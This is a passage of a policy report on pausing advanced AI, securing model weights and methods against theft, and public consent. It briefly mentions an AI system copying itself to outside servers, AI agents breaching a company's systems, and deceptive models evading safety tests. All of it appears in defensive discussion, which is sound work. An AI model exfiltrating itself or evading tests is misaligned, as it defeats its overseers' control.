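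Political obstacles to a pause may grow too. People could come to depend on AI at work or as a companion, and investors are already financing data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. AI companies will have more money for lobbying. Barnett rates company influence and refusal of inspections as reversible, since both could change if leaders became frightened enough. A war between the United States and China would be harder to recover from, because it would end the talks that any joint pause needs.

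Barnett gives no date by which governments must act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so governments might discover a point of no return only after passing it. The paper therefore recommends preparing now:

- Track existing AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location.
- Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places.
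- Develop ways to tell what chips are computing that could withstand a hostile state.
- Make developers report their models' abilities and any serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers.
- Begin sharing information with China, such as the locations of major data centres.

None of these preparations would stop AI development, and most would be useful even to a government that wanted only modest rules. Uncertainty about the deadline is a good argument for preparations with few drawbacks, like most of these, but a weaker one for an immediate halt, because an unknown deadline could justify almost any measure at almost any time. Some of the preparations have larger drawbacks. For example, Barnett would steer small buyers towards renting chips from large cloud companies, which would make chips easier to track but give those companies more power.

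### Conditions for ending a pause

An exit condition is what must be true before a pause or ban is lifted. Past treaties offer little help in writing one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified what would count as achieving the treaty's purpose and so end it for everyone. They mostly set out how one country could leave.

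Finke compared possible conditions by how accurately they would track the real danger and how easily countries could verify them. The table adds public consent, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands but Finke does not rate:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | Low | High | It expires whether or not AI has become safe |
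| Scientific agreement on safety | High | Medium | Governments may reject the experts' judgment |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safe use of today's AI is weak evidence about stronger AI |
| A joint development project | Medium | High | One essential country could refuse to join |
| Public consent | Not rated | Not rated | People may misjudge the danger |

A fixed term is simple and has many precedents. But companies that expected the pause to end on a known date could spend the final year preparing to race, and everyone with an interest in the decision would know when to lobby.

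Scientific agreement is the condition for ending a pause that most directly addresses the risk. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but a government that cared more about unemployment, or was more willing to take risks, might not want to be bound by the answer. They could instead ask the council to judge narrower technical questions, such as whether an AI system can resist attempts to make it do harm. But tests of this can mislead. In one that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no one got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

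Another problem with ending the ban after a period without incidents is that someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A joint project would remove much of the pressure to race, but it would still need its own rules for deciding when to go further. It might also become more powerful than any of its members, so governments could be reluctant to create it.

Requiring public consent would prevent a small group of experts and officials from deciding alone to end a pause. It can't replace a judgment about safety, though, since a popular AI system can still be dangerous. Companies and campaigners would also have a strong reason to influence public opinion, perhaps with the help of AI. Requiring both public consent and scientific agreement, as the Statement does, makes it less likely that a ban ends before it is safe to end it, but also makes it easier for a ban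 to outlast its purpose.

Finke concludes that nobody can write a good condition for ending a pause yet and recommends a pause in two stages. Restrictions would begin immediately and last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. The members would then have to accept those conditions, extend the restrictions by two years, or let the agreement end. The plan borrows from the ozone treaties, in which countries first agreed to study the problem, in the Vienna Convention, and later accepted binding limits, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would put the limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

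The weakness of this plan is that an extension would need the members' agreement, so a country that wanted to resume could refuse and wait for the restrictions to expire. Under the Statement, the ban would continue if members disagreed. Finke's five years are also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

A country threatened by extraordinary events could leave Finke's agreement early, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and members might need to respond to an outsider building one. *Article XV* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website is much stricter. That treaty would have no end date. A departing country would have to give a year's notice, as in the two-country draft, and help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after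 leaving. The stricter rule protects the remaining members better, but a government that feared being trapped might never join.

### Would AI leap ahead when the pause ended?

A common objection to a pause is that chips and ideas would accumulate while companies could not use them, and AI would then advance faster than if nobody had paused. People call this an overhang. *We're not ready: thoughts on pausing and responsible scaling* raised this concern about a partial pause that stopped large training runs but left companies free to improve algorithms and build up hardware.

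Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the objection more precise. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway recursive self-improvement about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, self-improvement would run 25 times faster, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, self-improvement would run roughly 600 times faster, and a year of progress would take less than a day. Anyone who broke the agreement could also immediately use every algorithm it had banned as too dangerous, because companies would have had to publish them.

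*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, accepts that this could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy the other's chips, or destroy its own before they were captured, and both would fall back on smaller reserves.

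Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to respond almost immediately, because even a few days' delay could be too long, and it would lose its own data centres too. It might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, by then a large part of the economy, to prevent a quick recovery. Meanwhile, the United States could have copied its improved model elsewhere. The threat therefore becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend more on AI.

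The usual reply to the overhang objection is that a body strong enough to impose a pause could also lift it gradually. Suppose that chips accumulated during a pause would allow training runs 100 times larger than before. If officials raised the limit threefold a year, companies would need about four years to reach that size, and officials could stop raising it if a new model looked dangerous. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats whether a pause is lifted suddenly or gradually as one of the main questions on which the objection depends.

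This reply works for a pause that ends by decision, but not for one that collapses, which could happen in many ways. A commenter on *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* lists elections, the death of a leader, shifts in power between countries, and better methods of hiding data centres. A member of the Plan A team gives about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decline within ten years. That is only a guess, but it means that an agreement needs a way to limit the damage if it fails, as well as a plan for lifting limits slowly.

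Evidence from other technologies is limited. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for examples of overhang and found none. That should make people less confident that a leap would follow a pause, but a worldwide pause on AI would be so unusual that history can't rule out a leap.

Faster progress after a pause might not increase the total risk. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a company that pauses while its chips accumulate, leaving out anything researchers might learn about safety during the pause. An early pause reduces the total risk because the company later progresses faster and spends less time at the most dangerous levels of ability. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk because an already dangerous model stays in use for longer. But the benefit of an early pause depends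 on assuming that crossing a given range of abilities quickly is no more dangerous in itself than crossing it slowly. People who worry about an overhang reject that assumption.

Forethought suggests freezing the number of chips instead and letting algorithms improve slowly. AI would then advance less abruptly if the pause collapsed, and governments could add chips later, which is easier than persuading people to destroy them. The main drawback, in Forethought's view, is that more capable AI would probably be safer if developers built it with more chips rather than better algorithms, because they could use models whose reasoning people can read. Secret projects can also get hold of algorithms more easily than chips. The MIRI draft would restrict both chips and research, which leaves the least potential for a sudden advance when the pause ends but gives researchers no stronger models to study.

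All these arguments assume that companies would keep buying chips during a pause. wolajacy (2026) expects the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Investors are paying for today's growth because they expect more capable AI, so a pause could end the boom and leave only the slower, long-term improvement in chips. Demand for existing AI services might soften the fall. If wolajacy is right, the overhang would be much smaller and Gan's countries could cooperate for longer. But wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, fearing that nobody could start again once the money had gone.

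## What does it take to keep advanced AI from being stolen or spread?

A treaty or pause that limits who may train powerful models doesn't stop someone from stealing one. Preventing advanced AI from being stolen or spread also requires protecting its weights, the methods used to build it and the chips that run it. Governments control access to chips, mainly through export rules. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to illegally export advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Protecting weights and methods is mostly up to the AI companies.

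### Why stolen weights can't be recovered

The main reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the research institute RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report focuses on weights because they hold the results of costly training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, but could perhaps work it out from the weights.

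The theft is permanent because the owner can't make the thief delete the copy or stop it from spreading further. The owner may not even notice the theft, since the original is still there. The thief also escapes the filters and user monitoring that run on the company's servers. According to RAND, leaks had put at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, permanently beyond its developer's control by mid-2024. RAND cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024.

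### Why training methods are harder to guard

A company can keep a model's weights, which are one enormous file, on a few servers, but a training method may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's work on weights to these methods, with help from 20 experts. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the central idea of the transformer is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation.

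The experts rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Employees can also give secrets away by accident, for instance in a conference talk. Deliberate theft happens too. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer for copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies.

The main defence is to divide research into compartments so that few people know everything. At the lower levels of protection, this just means sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Against leading state hackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add radio-shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships. They would also require holidays, since a colleague covering someone's work may notice something wrong. Against the most determined states,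 nobody could work on the most sensitive methods from home or belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

These measures would slow research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. They would also make it harder for the public to know what a company is building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which methods are worth these drawbacks.

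The security needed depends partly on who the thief is. Stolen weights work immediately but become outdated as newer models appear. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang would therefore usually gain more from weights, while a state with its own AI industry could gain more from methods. Secrecy may protect a method for only a few weeks before someone else discovers it.

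### RAND's five security levels

A developer's security level describes the most capable attackers it can stop from stealing its model weights. RAND identified 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, break-ins and bribery. It then asked its experts which attackers could carry out each kind.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the defences it needs |
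|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security, such as two-step logins and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | The same basics applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers, and outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Tightly controlled access through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of security |
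| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while chips are using them, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal because SL2 doesn't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. A company that follows industry best practice throughout could therefore still have its weights stolen by a single disgruntled engineer.

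Strength in one area of security doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its model weights stolen if someone bribes an administrator or finds a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The requirements for the highest levels are therefore based much more on informed judgment than on testing. Several interviewees said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record probably understates states' capabilities.

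The lists of defences are benchmarks, and RAND says they are not a complete standard. Unless an outsider has checked, a company's claim to have reached SL3 rests on its own interpretation of the lists.

### How a cap on outgoing data protects weights

The size of the weights gives defenders an unusual advantage. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that most valuable data, such as emails or source code, is small enough to leave a network quickly, but model weights are not. A company can limit how much data leaves its servers each day. If it enforces the limit outside those servers, the limit could hold even when an attacker controls them completely:

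minimum time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ daily limit

Without a limit, one terabyte of weights could leave over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A daily limit makes the theft much slower:

| Daily limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if the thief compresses it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 250 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 25 days |
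| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day | 6 hours |

Karvonen (2024) calculates in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that copying GPT-4's estimated two terabytes of weights at one gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days. The model would be obsolete long before then.

A popular AI service has to send out a lot of text, so its limit on outgoing data can't be very low. If its users receive 200 gigabytes a day, the limit must be at least that high, and a thief who used all of it could copy a terabyte in five days. But users would get no answers, and the company would notice. A thief who used only 5% of the limit to avoid attention would need 100 days. The company could also divide the traffic among ten sites, each with a limit of 20 gigabytes a day, so that someone who broke into one site would need at least 50 days.

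Karvonen also suggests checking outgoing data with a language model. Ordinary text is fairly predictable, so it has low perplexity (the measure OpenAI proposed for pacing), whereas weights disguised as text would probably look like noise. The company would then need to limit only the data that failed the check.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right about different systems, since a very low limit can work for a research cluster that sends out little data but not for a busy public service.

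Anthropic already uses upload limits, according to Rinberg, who studies them. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that they are part of the company's ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. The limits should also work against an AI system that tries to copy itself to outside computers, since they don't depend on who the thief is. They don't prevent the theft of training methods, because a page of notes is small enough to fit under any limit.

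### What companies had committed to by 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

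Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself because, it says, less careful developers would then set the pace. It gives the same reason for not pausing alone. For the weapons risk, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to complete several "moonshot" security projects, which it had launched by April 2026, and to keep detailed records of its AI development that AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage.

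This is a significant retreat. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Competition is also a weaker argument against security than against a pause, because pausing alone gives rivals time to catch up, while protecting weights and methods stops them from catching up by theft. Security would still bring some competitive disadvantage, since SL4 would make daily research slower and less convenient.

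Anthropic's recommendations also cover people who already have access. At the level of automated research, they include controls to stop even the chief executive from bypassing the company's rules on how staff may use its models. RAND's levels mostly concern keeping weights inside a company, so they would do little to stop a chief executive from misusing the weights there.

A published policy describes what the company intends but doesn't show how well its defences work, and companies have good reason not to disclose their weak points. The available evidence suggests that security has lagged behind the models. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although this was becoming less common. This practice would fail RAND's test for SL2. OpenAI tightened access to its weights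 only after the Hugging Face attack, and securing weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for delaying its pretraining run. Both companies probably thought their existing security wasn't good enough.

### Two cases from October 2026

AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into some of Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in other companies' software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), published on 28 October. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), relaying reporting by The Washington Post, says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal chat messages on Slack.

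Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it exposed only limited information from IT, sales and human resources. The company said weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion looks, because a dramatic result helps Cathedral, a young security company, and hurts Anthropic.

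The incident is therefore not evidence that an attacker could have stolen Claude, but it is more worrying for training methods, because employees might discuss them in meeting transcripts and chat messages. It also shows how much AI agents can do for an attacker. In 2024, RAND assigned attackers to levels based partly on their skill and staff. Agents that can find a way into a leading AI company in half a day may give small groups abilities that once required a large team.

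The other case involved an employee. On 30 September, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The company installed a camera, which recorded an engineer entering the room and checking behind the television, according to the FBI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested him on 9 October and that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

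Prosecutors still have to prove the charge, and they don't explain in their complaint why he might have wanted the recordings. If the accusation is true, it is a clear example of an insider targeting conversations rather than stored data. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for regular searches for unauthorised devices where a company keeps its weights, but an ordinary meeting room could easily fall outside that area.

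### Could companies reach SL5?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The most detailed plan for achieving SL5 is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the SL5 Task Force published in March and updated in June. The task force is a nonprofit whose technical programme involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. It wants nation-state-level security to be achievable by 2028 or 2029.

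The standard contains 43 controls and starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare, while a company can change its passwords in a day. One control is a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data, which keeps working even if nobody notices the theft. The SL5 Task Force says the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the secure area.

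Some of the technology needed to secure advanced AI is still missing. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate the AI chip's memory, and that makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical tampering. The Task Force's *Open Questions* says that if engineers can't secure the connections between distant data centres, staff would have to carry large amounts of data on physical storage devices, which could make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

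SL5 would require new buildings and custom hardware, but much of the burden would be lost productivity. Under RAND's benchmark, a company would have to leave a critical fault unrepaired if fixing it meant connecting an outside device to the isolated network. Few companies in a close race would adopt SL5 voluntarily.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort led by the US government. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, expects criminals and weaker states to become more dangerous as AI helps them attack. The think tank IFP, which published the proposal, wants the National Security Agency to help audit AI companies' software, which can run to billions of lines of code. IFP argues that each recommended step would improve security even if the country never completed the whole programme.

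Standards for less demanding security levels were also in development. At a July workshop held by the US standards agency NIST (2026), speakers presented the SL5 work, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. NIST then released draft guidance on threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified facilities, existing standards rarely deal adequately with the signals that electronic equipment gives off. It adds that normal monitoring tools may not be able to keep up with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre.

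Even if the Task Force meets its target, SL5 may come too late for the models that first need it. In September 2026, Amodei warned of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet within a year. If he is even roughly right, companies will have to protect very dangerous models for a year or more with defences weaker than SL5.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy much of a rival model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, developers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND lists distillation among the ways an attacker could steal a model's abilities.

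Distillation copies a model less completely than theft does, because the copy learns only what the answers reveal, and the copier must already have a decent model and enough chips. But it is much harder to prevent. A limit on outgoing data won't stop it, because the service has to send out answers, and a million answers of a thousand tokens each come to only about four gigabytes of text, less than half a per cent of a terabyte.

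RAND's SL3 benchmark includes limiting how many requests a user can make with one login and monitoring for suspicious ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also restrict what a model's public interface reveals about how it works. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a copier can look much like a large honest customer, especially if the copier spreads the questions over many accounts. A company could prevent distillation completely only by keeping the model to itself.

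Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute part of the success of China's DeepSeek to new methods, including distillation from models trained to reason. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek said its final training run cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The new methods reduced the advantage of having more chips, but DeepSeek still needed a lot of them.

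### Open-weight models

Security no longer matters for a model once its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. RAND says that guarding individual copies of a public model is pointless, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

There is a strong case for publishing the weights of many models. Independent researchers can study the inside of an open-weight model and retrain it, which they can't do through a chat window. Much alignment research outside the big companies therefore depends on such models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company. A small country or business can rely on one without worrying that a foreign supplier will cut it off or raise the price. Publication also spreads power, which addresses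 Scher and colleagues' worry about a handful of people controlling superintelligence.

The objection to publishing a model's weights is that, like theft, it can't be undone. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can block new ways of misusing it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training. This matters much more for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that can do little harm. People who support openness today could therefore reasonably oppose publishing a much more capable model later.

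Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction for training methods. Sharing a method that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from sharing one that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. But most methods improve AI in general, and the researchers consider it highly contested whether to spread or control these.

A company gains more by protecting its weights when open-weight models are further behind the frontier. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, which is a rough guide to how far behind open-weight models are, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. Open-weight models would be further behind if those companies kept their best models private.

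On that estimate, even perfect security at an American company might delay the spread of a new ability by less than a year. Software companies could use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Protecting weights for longer would achieve much less unless other developers also stopped publishing theirs. Even if they all stopped, better algorithms would keep making it cheaper for newcomers to train their own models.

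If recursive self-improvement began, models could change more in a few months than they now do in years, so a lead of a few months would be far more valuable. A thief who stole the weights at that point could gain much more than a few months' head start.

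## What part could the public play in deciding?

Companies can tighten their security, and governments can negotiate a treaty, without consulting anyone else. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in". The public could play at least four roles in such a decision:

- agreeing, or refusing to agree, to a risk that falls on everyone
- pressing governments to act
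- helping to write the rules
- giving an agreement enough legitimacy to outlast the leaders who signed it

Different forms of public involvement suit different roles. A protest movement can frighten a government into acting, but it is badly suited to drafting a rule about training compute. A few hundred people chosen by lot could do that drafting, though they couldn't make a government adopt the rule.

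### The argument from consent

A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10% chance of death only if the patient agrees to it. When Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%, he is describing a risk to about eight billion people, almost none of whom have agreed to it. Most of them can't vote in the United States, where his company is based, and won't share in its profits.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore extends this argument to plans for preventing a catastrophe. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she objected that the scenario *AI 2027* treats the public as a population for elites to protect. She thinks people deserve a say in how others protect them, as well as in how AI disrupts their lives.

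The argument for consent supports collective consent, through a process that the losing side could also accept. If every individual had to agree, a single refusal would block any decision. Societies let planes fly over houses without asking each resident, and rely on a fair procedure for making the rules. The same argument applies to a pause, because someone with a disease that more capable AI might have cured would bear some of the harm from waiting without having agreed to it.

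Most people can't tell whether a safety test would catch a deceptive model, and a common objection is that the public therefore lacks the expertise to decide. One reply is to give experts and the public different questions. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary people are well placed to judge what a society values and how much risk it should bear, which usually doesn't require diagnosing a technical problem. They could decide, for example, to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe but not a one-in-a-hundred chance. Engineers would then estimate the risk from a particular system.

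The public can best decide how much risk to accept when experts roughly agree on how large the risk is, as they do for passenger aircraft. Expert estimates of the risk from superintelligence differ enormously, so the public would also have to judge which experts to believe, and whoever chose the experts would have a lot of influence. Letting each side call its own witnesses, as in a court, would reduce that influence. Expert disagreement doesn't justify leaving the decision to AI companies, because their executives know more about AI than most people do but have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should face.

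### What polls find

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from that year:

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% said AI was advancing too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI in the US was developing too fast |
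| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 30% said companies should stop, and 47% said they should slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 12% said companies should stop, and 43% said they should slow down |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% said the use of AI was moving too quickly |

The share who wanted companies to stop was two and a half times as large in the Quinnipiac poll as in the CBS poll a week earlier. Wording probably explains much of the difference. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes stopping sound temporary and sensible. CBS offered "stop development" as one of four choices. People could cite the Quinnipiac poll to argue that the public supports a halt, or the CBS poll to argue that it doesn't.

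The pollsters also found their respondents in different ways. YouGov, which ran two of these polls, uses a panel of people who have signed up online. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) left out all such polls because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

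Roser compared five surveys that used random samples, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, when Pew introduced the question slightly differently, the ratio of more concerned to more excited was about two to one. Many people choose a middle option when a survey offers one, as 37% did in Pew's 2026 survey.

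When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but a person can be somewhat concerned about a possibility they think very unlikely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which only 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

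None of these questions mentioned a treaty or a ban on superintelligence, but a survey of US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025) came closer. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute published the survey in the same month as its *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it had an interest in the result, but the findings are fairly close to Quinnipiac's a year later. Respondents most wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI should develop. They ranked the companies building it fourth.

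### Do worries about AI change votes?

Few voters treat AI as a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2% both did so and thought extinction from AI was likely. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Jain's title says that these people "don't care", but they may doubt that their vote would make a difference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

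The fight over AI in the November 2026 midterm campaign was often about data centres. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported in March that 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres had become prominent in major races by October. A candidate who wins by promising to keep electricity bills down has no mandate for a treaty on superintelligence, even if blocking data centres slows AI.

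Democrats also attacked President Trump for resisting AI regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But in the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could benefit if it convinces people that it has the right approach. The industry was trying to elect its own allies. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had put tens of millions of dollars into helping AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

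All these figures predate election day, so they describe what candidates were responding to and can't show whether AI changed any votes. Even a landslide for candidates who wanted a slowdown would be hard to interpret as consent to one, because people also vote on prices, health care and much else.

Organised groups can put pressure on politicians without winning an election over AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, among others. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight at the Pro-Human Assembly, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Such an alliance helps get politicians'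 attention, but it may split once its members have to agree on the details.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to study a question and recommend a decision. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members question experts and interested groups, discuss the evidence with facilitators' help, and agree on recommendations. Most assemblies have tens to hundreds of members and last from a few hours to several months, according to *Frequently asked questions* from a project on AI and democracy. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites a count of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021 from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

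A poll records what people think now, often about something they have barely considered. An assembly is meant to find out what a similar group would think after studying the question. Its size matters less than people might expect. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error on a percentage near 50 is:

margin of error in percentage points ≈ 98 ÷ √(number of people)

That gives about 10 points for 100 people, 3 points for 1,000 and 1 point for 10,000. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has found that assemblies of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to agree on the same things.

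The formula assumes that everyone invited is equally likely to take part, which is never true. People with spare time and an interest in politics accept more often. Organisers can correct for age or region more easily than for curiosity or distrust of official invitations.

A citizens' assembly can change policy only if somebody with power acts on its recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a 2018 referendum in which voters changed the constitution. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate turned a national emissions target into detailed proposals, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. Both assemblies did careful work, but the Irish one also had a route to a binding public vote.

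The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on deliberation and selecting citizens by lottery, and argues that they should pay more attention to groups of citizens who shape politics over time. Relying on temporary assemblies is a serious problem for a pause that might last decades, because their members go home afterwards and may not be around to object if a later government abandons their conclusions. A union or a political party can keep up the pressure for years.

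### What happened when people deliberated about AI

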